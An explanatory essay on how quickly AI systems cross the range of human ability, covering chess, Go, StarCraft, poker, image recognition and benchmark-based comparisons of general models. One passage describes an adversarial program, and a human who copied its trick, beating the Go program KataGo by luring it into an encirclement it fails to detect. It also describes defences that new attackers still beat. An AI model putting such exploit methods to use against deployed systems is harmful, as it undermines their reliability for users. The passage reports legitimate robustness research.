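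Alexander's third explanation resembles the idea of strange intelligence. A self-driving car may have superhuman reflexes but handle unusual situations very badly, so its overall performance may fall between a bad driver's and a good one's. He accepted that this happens, but was surprised that such different strengths and weaknesses so often average out within the human range.

A Slate Star Codex reader had a good answer to this, which is that people only compare humans with machines where both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest between an accountant and a spreadsheet at adding, or between a politician and a computer at making friends. So the fields everyone remembers are those where machines spent a long time near the human level.

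Finally, Alexander suggested that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences between humans are large by comparison. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 and kept gaining four points a year, it would reach the village idiot seven and a half years later and Einstein 37 and a half years after that.

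Alexander tried to check this with brain sizes. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. He concluded that the largest and smallest human brains might differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. This comparison favours his theory, since the first difference is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is at least 550. But he noted that most harmful mutations probably impair the brain without shrinking it, so volume would understate how much people differ.

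The answer also depends on whether we measure gaps as differences or ratios. Alexander compared humans to whales, pointing out that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This is true if we subtract the weights, but not if we divide them. An elephant is more than a trillion times as heavy as a bacterium, while no blue whale subspecies is even ten times as heavy as another. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could come from the same ambiguity, and neither specified a unit.

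A wide human range is not entirely reassuring, even if AI needs decades to cross it. Humans evolved from apes in a short time by evolutionary standards. Alexander worried that this means intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

### Do Einstein's achievements show a wide range?

In 1905, Einstein proposed that light comes in packets, explained the random motion of tiny particles in a fluid, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) uses this record to argue that small differences between brains near the top lead to very large differences in achievement. Einstein accomplished far more than other leading physicists, though his brain had the same basic structure as theirs and he had not had three times as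 much training.

The post compares a person 5.4 SDs above average (about one in 30 million on a normal curve) with one 6.4 SDs above (about one in 13 billion). It warns that an AI system near Einstein's level might likewise be able to do vastly more after only a small improvement, even if it plays no part in improving itself. On this view, crossing the human range takes only small changes, even though achievements within it vary widely.

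One reader pointed out a hidden assumption that intelligence follows a normal curve. If it does, the smartest person alive is probably only slightly ahead of the next. Among the roughly 1.7 billion people alive in 1905, the expected lead would be about 0.16 SD, or two to three IQ points. A lead that small could explain Einstein's record only if achievement rises very steeply with intelligence. But we don't know that the curve is normal at such extremes, and Einstein may have been much further ahead.

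Another reader thought the reasoning was close to circular. Only the person at the front of a field can make its next discovery, so a slight lead can produce a long list of firsts. If a rival had published special relativity in 1904, Einstein's list would be shorter, although his brain would be the same. The list shows that he was ahead of other physicists, but not by how much. The same objection applies to anyone who cites general relativity as proof that Einstein was far above the village idiot.

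Einstein's brain may also have been unusually suited to abstract physics, rather than better in general. Humans faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at abstract physics, so a few small genetic changes could have made him far better at it than his colleagues. Developers already train AI systems heavily on abstract reasoning, which would leave less room for a similar jump. A jump could still happen at a task that developers hadn't thought to train for.

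On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky offered a thought experiment on the other side, in which a virus kills so many highly intelligent people that the whole intelligence curve moves down by one SD. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists. They would be people who might have managed a fast-food restaurant in our world, but schools would have treated them as bright from an early age and taught them accordingly.

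He is probably right that universities would fill their posts, but the new physicists might discover much less. On a normal curve, the number of people at least four standard deviations above the old average would fall by a factor of about 110. If some discoveries need people at that level, physics would slow down a lot.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether intelligence and power rise together regularly. In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, he noted Bostrom's point that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the world. But a much larger increase earlier, on the way to the first humans, had no such effect. A small improvement to a mind may therefore change a great deal or almost nothing, depending on where it comes.

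### Extrapolating from brain size

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) is about how much smarter an AI system gets with ten times the effective compute, and one of its footnotes gives a version of the argument with numbers. One standard deviation (SD) of human brain volume is about 12%, and people with brains one SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests on average.

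To make a brain ten times as large in steps of 12%, we need:

ln(10) / ln(1.12) ≈ 20 steps

At 0.3 SDs of IQ per step, that comes to about 6 SDs. On a normal curve, only one person in a billion is that far above average. If training computation grows in proportion to brain size, ten times as much computation would take a machine from the level of an average person to about the level of the best person alive.

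The result is smaller if computation grows faster than brain size. A larger brain has more neurons, and each may connect to more of the others. If the number of connections grows with the square of the volume, a brain 12% larger does about 25% more computation, and reaching ten times the computation takes only about ten such increases in size. The gain is then 3 SDs, roughly the level of the best person in 740. For a case halfway between the two, Redwood Research gives 5 SDs, though the same arithmetic yields about 4.

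If effective compute grew by one OOM a year, these estimates imply that AI would take one or two years to go from the level of an average person to that of the best. That is much slower than Bostrom's few moments, but still fast.

There are good reasons not to rely on this calculation. A correlation of 0.3 means that brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ, and size may not cause all of that. Ageing shrinks brains and also lowers test scores in other ways. People with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better built. If so, enlarging a brain without those other advantages would help less than the correlation suggests.

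The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the evidence. It assumes that the trend continues for 20 steps of 12%, but the 46 men in Alexander's sample spanned only about three steps from the smallest brain to the largest. Whales have much larger brains than people and don't seem to be cleverer. IQ tests rank people against one another, so a score 6 SDs above average has no clear meaning when there is hardly anyone to compare it with.

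The estimate could also be too low. A person with a larger brain doesn't get a longer childhood or more books to learn from, but developers can train a larger model on more data. Redwood Research gives the brain comparison some weight but relies more on past AI models, which suggest a gain of only about one SD per OOM.

### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025, someone wrote on social media that the chart with a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but added that it was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also thought that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

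People then argued about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some had read the 2008 essay as a claim about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, and they couldn't see what recent evidence had refuted it. A critic who had welcomed the admission accepted this reading and apologised for misunderstanding him. Yudkowsky replied that the critic had understood him correctly the first time. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't been talking about intelligence beyond Einstein's.

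He thereby concedes the fourth step of the argument, at least for the kind of AI that developers have built. The similarity of human brains did not make AI cross the human range as quickly as he had expected.

His defenders said that even ten years would look like a nearly vertical line on a chart of AI's whole history. His critics answered that nobody had been talking about ten years. In an older debate, Yudkowsky had described a "fast" rise as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was describing an AI system getting far ahead of everything else in the world, which isn't quite the same as predicting that AI will cross the human range quickly. Still, anyone who took Bostrom's "few moments" seriously would have prepared for something very different from what happened.

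An earlier test of the argument, proposed in 2023, treated GPT-2 (2019) as roughly equal to a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (2023) as above the village idiot. If AI had covered that distance in four years and the rest of the human range was tiny by comparison, an Einstein-level system should have followed within about a year, but none did. Others rejected these comparisons because GPT-4 could write a decent essay but could not have walked across a room.

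Some of Yudkowsky's defenders go further and say that language models don't test the argument. In their view, these models learned to imitate human writing and make up for weak reasoning with vast knowledge, so their slow progress is little evidence about a machine that thinks as people do. They still expect such a machine to pass from village idiot to Einstein very quickly. They may be right, but they could use the same reasoning to dismiss any AI system that spends years in the human range, so the prediction is very hard to check until someone builds a machine that thinks as people do.

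## How long did AI take to pass humans at games and image recognition, and how far beyond them did it go?

Games offer the longest record of AI crossing the human range, because players kept scores and rankings long before anyone built a computer.

### Chess and draughts

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the world's best, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The starting date is less certain than the end date. It comes from a chart by Hans Moravec that gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800 without citing a source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, although the first complete chess program seems to date from 1957.

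AI Impacts dates the point when chess programs passed the best humans to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, higher than any human rating before or since. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list and gives 2005. Many people would choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but six games are too few to show which of two close rivals is stronger. Though a difference of eight or nine years matters little over half a century, it greatly changes the estimate of how long computers took to get from master to champion.

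The Swedish list also shows that programs passed the human champions without much change of pace. Its top program had 1631 points in 1984, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020, a gain of about 58 points a year up to the level of the best human and 47 a year afterwards. Each program ran on the hardware of its day, so faster chips explain part of the gain. At 58 points a year, programs would take about 11 years to get from 2200, a strong tournament player's rating, to Kasparov's 2851.

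Draughts took almost as long. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first program to 1951 and beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's newsletter called one of America's foremost players. Nealey had no tournament results to support that claim at the time, and won the Connecticut championship four years later.

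In 1994 the draughts program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. That makes the crossing time about 38 years. But Tinsley was far better than his closest human rival, and without him Chinook would probably have passed the best human sooner.

Draughts is also the clearest case of a game in which programs can no longer improve against a perfect opponent. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, and found a strategy that never loses. A future program could still do better against people, because the proof doesn't give the best reply to every mistake. For example, two moves might both keep the draw, and so count as equally good in the proof, but one might set a trap that most people fall into, which gives the program a better chance of winning.

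### Go

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and superhuman in 2017, when AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Programs therefore took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to superhuman. Grace can't be more exact because early programs rarely played in tournaments, so she had to rely on informed guesses about their strength.

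AI passed through the last part of the human range in Go much faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give the two versions Elo ratings of 3,144 and 3,739. A forecaster who measured only from the win over Fan Hui to the win over Lee Sedol would report five months.

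### StarCraft and poker

In the computer game StarCraft, players build up an economy and an army and fight in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, has the impression from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs that these could beat a newcomer as soon as the game was released in 1998. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. Komincz had finished about 13th in that year's main professional circuit, so programs took about 20 years, across the two games, to reach a high professional level.

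Critics told Scientific American that the contest was unfair. AlphaStar could see the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* explains that dividing attention is a large part of StarCraft. A program with a wider view therefore skips some of the task. MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game the following month, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*.

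DeepMind then gave AlphaStar a camera view and limited it to 22 actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute, while professionals make more than 300. Under these rules it ranked above 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. One player in 500 still ranked above it, so it played at a professional level but not a superhuman one.

Poker programs took 18 years to go from above-average to practically unbeatable play in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts from Loki in 1997, which played better than average against several opponents at once, to Cepheus in 2015, whose strategy for the two-player game nobody can expect to beat by any useful amount. But Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, so programs took only about ten years to go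 from above-average play to beating professionals.

### Photographs and eye scans

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known test, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs reached the level of an untrained person in 2012 and that of a trained person three years later, in 2015. Programs had taken at least 14 years to reach the untrained level, counting from a pioneering program of 1998.

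The human scores are unreliable, since the untrained group was just five people, made up of AI Impacts' researchers and some friends. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, the 2012 program, scored 84.7%, above the median volunteer but below the best. Programs passed the best volunteer in 2014. Counting from then, they took about one year to cross the human range.

The trained level comes from one person, the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. This annotator got 5.1% of 1,500 photographs wrong, compared with 4.5% for the 2015 program. With a sample of that size, chance could easily shift the annotator's score by half a percentage point. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses the same 5.1% as the level of an average human. It counts a program as a beginner at about twice that error rate and as superhuman at half of it. By that measure,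 programs took four years to go from beginner to superhuman, from 2013 to 2017.

The scores now have little room to improve, partly because about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. A program can still have an error rate below 6%, because one of its five guesses may happen to match a wrong label. A 2016 system had an error rate of 3.3%, and its developers attributed only 43% of those errors to the program, or about 1.4% of all images. In the rest, the label was wrong, described a less noticeable object, or meant nearly the same as the program's answer, as with "monitor" and "desktop computer".

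Detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, is a more practical test of image recognition. Doctors diagnose it from photographs of the back of the eye. Researchers score a program by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs from 1996 and 2016 with the average of 14 ophthalmologists. The table applies their sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

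| Who reads the images | Cases found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 program | 88 | 149 |
| Average ophthalmologist | 82 | 45 |
| Google's 2016 program | 97 or 98 | 59 |

The 1996 program found more cases than the doctors did, but it raised three times as many false alarms. By 2016, Google's program was about level with eight ophthalmologists overall. Johnson's summary says this took around ten years, but the two programs are 20 years apart. Neither date shows when programs reached base skill, because nobody measured how well untrained adults read these images.

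The result also depends on which doctors take part. In a 2019 study (Medical Xpress, 2019), the algorithm was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but not significantly more accurate than retina specialists. Algorithms have performed less impressively in clinics. A review in Retinal Physician describes a trial of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. A program that matches doctors on one set of images can evidently do worse than they do on photographs from other cameras and patients.

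### Table tennis

In table tennis, which also requires physical skill, AI has so far passed some human players but not the best. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a robot arm against 29 people of varying ability. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to every advanced player. The humans did all the serving because the robot couldn't.

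Sony's robot Ace got much further. Its developers reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that it had won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony has since reported wins over professionals. Ace tracks the ball with cameras around the court, giving it a view no human player has, much like AlphaStar's view of the map. It has not played a long series against the world's best, so nobody can yet give a date for AI surpassing them.

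Engineers have built table tennis robots since the 1980s, but for decades the robots played worse than a decent amateur. Going from that level to competing with professionals took about two years. That figure compares robots from two companies with different hardware, so it is weak evidence of how fast either one was improving.

### Which clock should a forecaster use?

The endpoints change most of these crossing times a great deal:

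| Task | Start and finish | Years | With other endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to above the best human rating (2006) | 49 | 40 to Deep Blue's win; about 11 from 2200 points to Kasparov's peak |
| Draughts | Beginner (about 1956) to level with Tinsley (1994) | 38 | 51 to the proof of perfect play |
| Go | Beginner (by 1987) to above the best human (2017) | Over 30 | 5 months from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol |
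| StarCraft | Newcomer (1998) to strong professional (2018) | About 20 | No finish if the endpoint is the best human |
| Limit poker | Above average (1997) to unbeatable (2015) | 18 | About 10 to beating a team of professionals |
| ImageNet | Median volunteer (2012) to trained annotator (2015) | 3 | About 1 from the best volunteer |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below ophthalmologists (1996) to level with them (2016) | 20 | No finish if the endpoint is retina specialists |

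Measuring a single system's training time changes the answer even more. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. After 3 hours it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

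Redwood Research looks at a narrower part of the same curve. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4000, somewhat above the best human. Those 25 hours and the 30 years in Grace's count are both correct, because they measure different things.

The training run was short because the research it depended on was already finished. For example, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a newer type of neural network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Unlike most real jobs, the game could also be simulated perfectly from its rules, so the program could play 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

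Training time in hours also doesn't show how much hardware was used. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours. But 5,000 specialised chips were generating its practice games, which would have taken one such chip more than two years.

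Much of the finished AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from searching through possible continuations before each move, which training time does not measure. *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that this search adds around 2,000 Elo points. Without it, the fully trained network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

The time the whole field took is a suitable basis for forecasting a skill for which nobody yet has a working method, because it includes the false starts, the wait for better chips and the years when few people were trying. A government estimating how long machines and people might work side by side in some profession should also start with this figure, then consider whether today's larger budgets would shorten the wait.

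Measuring time within a single training run is useful to a developer who already has the method and wants to know how often to test a system as it trains. Someone who checked AlphaGo Zero only every two days would have seen random moves at the first check and a superhuman player at the second.

Forecasters can convert computation into years by assuming a growth rate for effective compute. Training AlphaGo Zero from hour 15 to hour 40 multiplied the total computation used by about 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, an increase of that size would take about five months. Redwood Research estimates that AlphaGo Zero improved by 1.9 standard deviations of skill among Go players over those 25 hours, or roughly 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude.

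Redwood Research warns that this is probably too fast. Developers usually make a network's adjustments smaller as training goes on, which can produce a late jump in strength. A run planned to stop at hour 15 would have made its small adjustments earlier and ended up stronger than AlphaGo Zero was at that hour. Network size matters too. A larger network that DeepMind trained for 40 days seems to have needed more computation to reach both 2400 and 4000, although it finished far higher. The fairest comparison would use a separate, well-planned run for each level of skill, but DeepMind published no such series.

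### A sample made mostly of games

Seven finished or nearly finished cases are a small sample, and five of them are games. Games have fixed rules and clear winners, and a program can practise them without breaking anything or waiting for results, which should make them easier for AI than most work. But companies now spend far more on AI for office jobs than was spent on computer draughts, and the extra money should speed up progress on those jobs.

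The sample also compares tasks from different eras. Programmers began on chess and draughts with the computers of the 1950s, while ImageNet's three years fell in the middle of a boom in neural networks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tasks themselves. Go programs took nearly 30 years to get from beginner to strong amateur and then about two to pass the professionals, which suggests that the era matters a lot. The sample is also biased towards short times, because it leaves out tasks where AI hasn't yet passed humans.

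These cases show that AI can take decades to cross the range of human skill, even at a task where it later far surpasses the best humans. This refutes the idea that AI must cross that range within weeks because human brains are similar to one another. The cases don't establish a typical crossing time that a forecaster could apply to law or biology.

### How far ahead are chess engines?

Judged by ratings alone, chess programs are far ahead of the best humans. In 2020, the top program on the Swedish computer chess rating list was 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. With that gap, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about two points in 100 games. *Leela Chess Zero vs Stockfish* lists even higher ratings, 3623 and 3639, for the two finalists in an engine-only tournament.

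These numbers aren't exactly comparable to human ratings, because they come from a separate pool of players. Top engines now play almost entirely against each other, so a whole engine list can be too high or too low compared with human ratings.

Frequent draws also compress Elo ratings in chess compared with those in shogi or Go, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues note. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points.

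Ratings can err in the other direction when programs train against themselves. Suppose each new version beats the last one 76% of the time, partly by exploiting weaknesses that only its predecessor has. After ten versions, the program's rating will have risen by 2,000 points, but its advantage over humans will have grown by less. DeepMind limited this problem by including AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when it calculated its Go ratings, which would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

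Handicap matches directly measure AI's lead over people. In chess, the engine starts without one of its pieces, and its lead is measured by how much material it can give up before a strong human scores 50%. Most recent matches involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela's developers train special networks for playing a piece down.

Leela Chess Zero (2024) reports that Leela started each game without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and won 14 of 18 games and drew two. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 of 21 games against grandmasters on the same terms and lost 10.

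Hikaru Nakamura, one of the three highest-rated players in the world, did no better in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, grandmaster Larry Kaufman gives the scores as 14–2 to Leela when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Nakamura drew an even faster match in which Leela started without its queen.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20–14. The others often failed to win positions in which they were still a piece ahead.

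Extra time helps humans a great deal. Awonder Liang, a grandmaster rated 2687, played 14 games against the chess engine Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. He won one, drew seven and lost six, with all six losses in the ten blitz games (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Joel Benjamin played Leela at the same odds but at a classical pace, with hours for each game. He led 4–3 with one game left, so he could do no worse than tie (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

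The largest classical test took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela played without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In each loss, the human's move accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings, so the result may understate Leela's strength.

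Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds bots, estimates from these games that a classical match would be even against a human rated about 2400 if Leela gives a rook, or about 2600 if it gives a knight. A world-class player rated 2800 would then score about 76% with an extra knight. So the engine's lead over the best human is worth somewhat less than a knight in slow games but more than a rook in blitz. The knight estimate is rough, since only two games at Jerusalem used that handicap, and Leela was playing at blitz speed on a home computer.

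Leela's results at odds have improved quickly. Its queen-for-knight version once performed at about 2250 on the website Lichess in games of moderate length, and by March 2026 Kaufman put it at about 2800 in blitz. Some of that rise comes from the faster games, but much of it comes from learning to play against people. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates every move in a lost position as equally bad, while the odds networks keep the position complicated until the opponent makes a mistake. In chess, as in draughts, a program can keep improving against humans when it has almost nothing left to learn about perfect play.

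### How far ahead are Go programs?

Go's handicap stones allow a similar test. In January 2018 Ke Jie took two stones against FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, and lost. Since then, estimates of the handicap top professionals need have usually been two or three stones, but no long series of matches supports them the way Leela's games do for chess.

A lead of two or three stones seems small next to the 30 to 40 ranks between a newcomer and the best professionals, but it looks far larger in ratings. The final AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, which is 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. With a gap that size, the stronger player would be expected to lose about one game in 4,000. Self-play inflates the ratings, which explains part of the difference, but part of it is real, because strong players make so few mistakes that even one extra stone decides most games between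 them.

An average lead over humans also doesn't rule out serious weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker did not play well in general, but it got KataGo to surround a small group of stones and then encircled the surrounding stones. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save them.

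In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. By the strict definition, KataGo was no longer superhuman, though it would still beat any professional who played normally.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the trap. KataGo's developers had already trained one version of the program on examples of it. Tseng's team trained another through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and built a third with a different kind of neural network. Some resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three in most games, usually with another form of the same encirclement.

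## How fast are general-purpose AI models moving through the human range?

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so DeepMind could rate it against human players. A general-purpose model answers chemistry questions, writes programs and predicts elections, and few of these tasks have champions or ratings. To place such a model in the human range, researchers have to combine scores from many tests, which different people took under different conditions.

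### One scale for people and models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) attempts to place AI models on a scale of human expertise. It builds on a method that uses a large table of test scores to estimate a difficulty for every test and a capability for every model. A model should score near the top of a test if its capability is far above the test's difficulty, and near the bottom if it is far below. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

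The analysts then added groups of people to the table, treating each group as another model. The results below leave out eight of the 38 tests, mostly the common-sense ones that had distorted the human ranking.

| Group | Typical members | Capability | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Paid online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
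| Domain expert | Specialists with PhD-level training | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | Experts answering as a group | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | An olympiad gold medallist | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

On this scale, the gap between an average human and an expert is the same size as the gap between an expert and a top performer, at 1.99 points each. Both gaps also take 29 months to cross, but this is not extra evidence, because the analysts drew a straight line through the leading models' scores and equal gaps on a straight line always take equal time. Still, the result suggests that a model that has matched experts is not yet close to the top of the human range.

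The forecast for top performers has a 95% range of May 2027 to March 2028, which assumes that the estimate of 4.53 is exactly right. That estimate comes from two people. One, who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 90% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. The other, a top player at working out where a photograph was taken, also scored 90%. As with error rates, a few more correct answers near the top of a test change the estimate a lot, so the forecast could have been different if either person had scored slightly higher.

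Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each. A reader also objected that average humans and experts are still employable, so models can't have overtaken them. The Policy Lab replied that models had beaten real experts on closed questions with definite answers, but that this doesn't mean they can replace an expert at work.

### Four scales instead of one

Around the start of September 2026, the same analysts published a follow-up with four abilities instead of one. The tests draw on these abilities in different proportions, so a model can be strong at one and weak at another. The analysts named each ability after the tests that depend on it most.

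For scientific knowledge and reasoning, the analysts estimate an 85–95% probability that leading models have passed every human group, including top performers. In long computer tasks, such as fixing a large program, leading models were only just reaching the level of skilled generalists, and the analysts expect them to pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In abstract visual puzzles, models have probably passed the average human, and the analysts expect them to reach experts by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028. The analysts made no forecast for the fourth ability, which covers older question-and-answer tests, because developers no longer run those tests on their best models.

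The single date of October 2027 for top performers has therefore turned into one date that has already passed and another in mid-2028.

The result for science is less impressive than it sounds, because the tests reward recall of facts from across a whole field, which no specialist can match as well as a model trained on most of the textbooks. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry, specialists scored 43% and the best model 81%. On the biology version, the scores were about 61% and 88%. The follow-up also ranks every model since 2023 above all the human groups at answering technical questions, whereas the earlier analysis, by the same people, found that models reached the experts in May 2025, about two years later.

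The underlying problem is a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The analysts got more stable results by adding assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the analysts built in the correct order of the human groups rather than finding it.

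Even then, only six of the ten runs agreed on where to place the human groups. The other four placed models below the average human at abstract visual puzzles and predicted that models would soon pass every human group at long computer tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so we can't yet tell from these data whether AI has passed an ordinary adult at these puzzles.

### Percentiles among virologists

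Group averages also don't show how much experts differ from one another. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, has a score for each virologist who took it, so models can be ranked among them. The best model in mid-2023 was at the 43rd percentile of these experts, and the best in April 2025 was at the 94th. If the experts' scores follow a normal curve, the best model went from 0.18 SDs below the average virologist to 1.55 above, a gain of about 0.9 SDs a year.

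At that pace, AI would take about three and a half years to go from the median expert to the best in a thousand. But only a few dozen virologists took the test, so just two or three scored higher than the model, which was at the 94th percentile. Nobody knows how much better the best virologist in the world would have done. The test also consists of written questions, and a person who answers them well may still be bad at lab work.

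Models passed the median virologist on this test around the end of 2023. In the Policy Lab's first analysis, they reach the level of experts in general about a year and a half later.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, models have gone from school exercises to problems that no human had solved. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that five years earlier, every AI system struggled with simple word problems for young children. In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the time the mathematician Daniel Litt spoke to Epoch AI, virtually every leading model had done so.

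That covers a large part of the human range. On the hardest problems of the test where the olympiad medallist scored 90%, a computer science PhD student, who was clearly much better at mathematics than most adults, scored only 40%. Each figure comes from one person.

For harder problems, Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of 300 questions that range from undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest held in 2025 to find out. About forty outstanding undergraduates and specialists formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours and internet access to answer 23 questions.

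The average team solved 19% of the questions, and OpenAI's model o4-mini solved five, or 22%. The eight teams together solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right, and these included all five that the model solved.

It is unclear which human figure should count. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so 19% is probably too low for a well-chosen team. The 35% is too high because it gives people eight attempts at each question, while the model had one. Epoch AI raised the two figures to about 30% and 52% to adjust for the contest's questions being harder than the full set's. With the same adjustment, o4-mini would be expected to score 37% on the full set, but it scored 19%. The Policy Lab used the unadjusted 35% as one of its two scores for a committee of experts.

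Epoch AI expected models to pass any reasonable version of the human score by the end of 2025. By then, models were solving problems that the question writers had intended only for top experts.

After that, comparisons with a human score stopped being useful because models began to solve problems that no human had solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own by July 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. They rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal.

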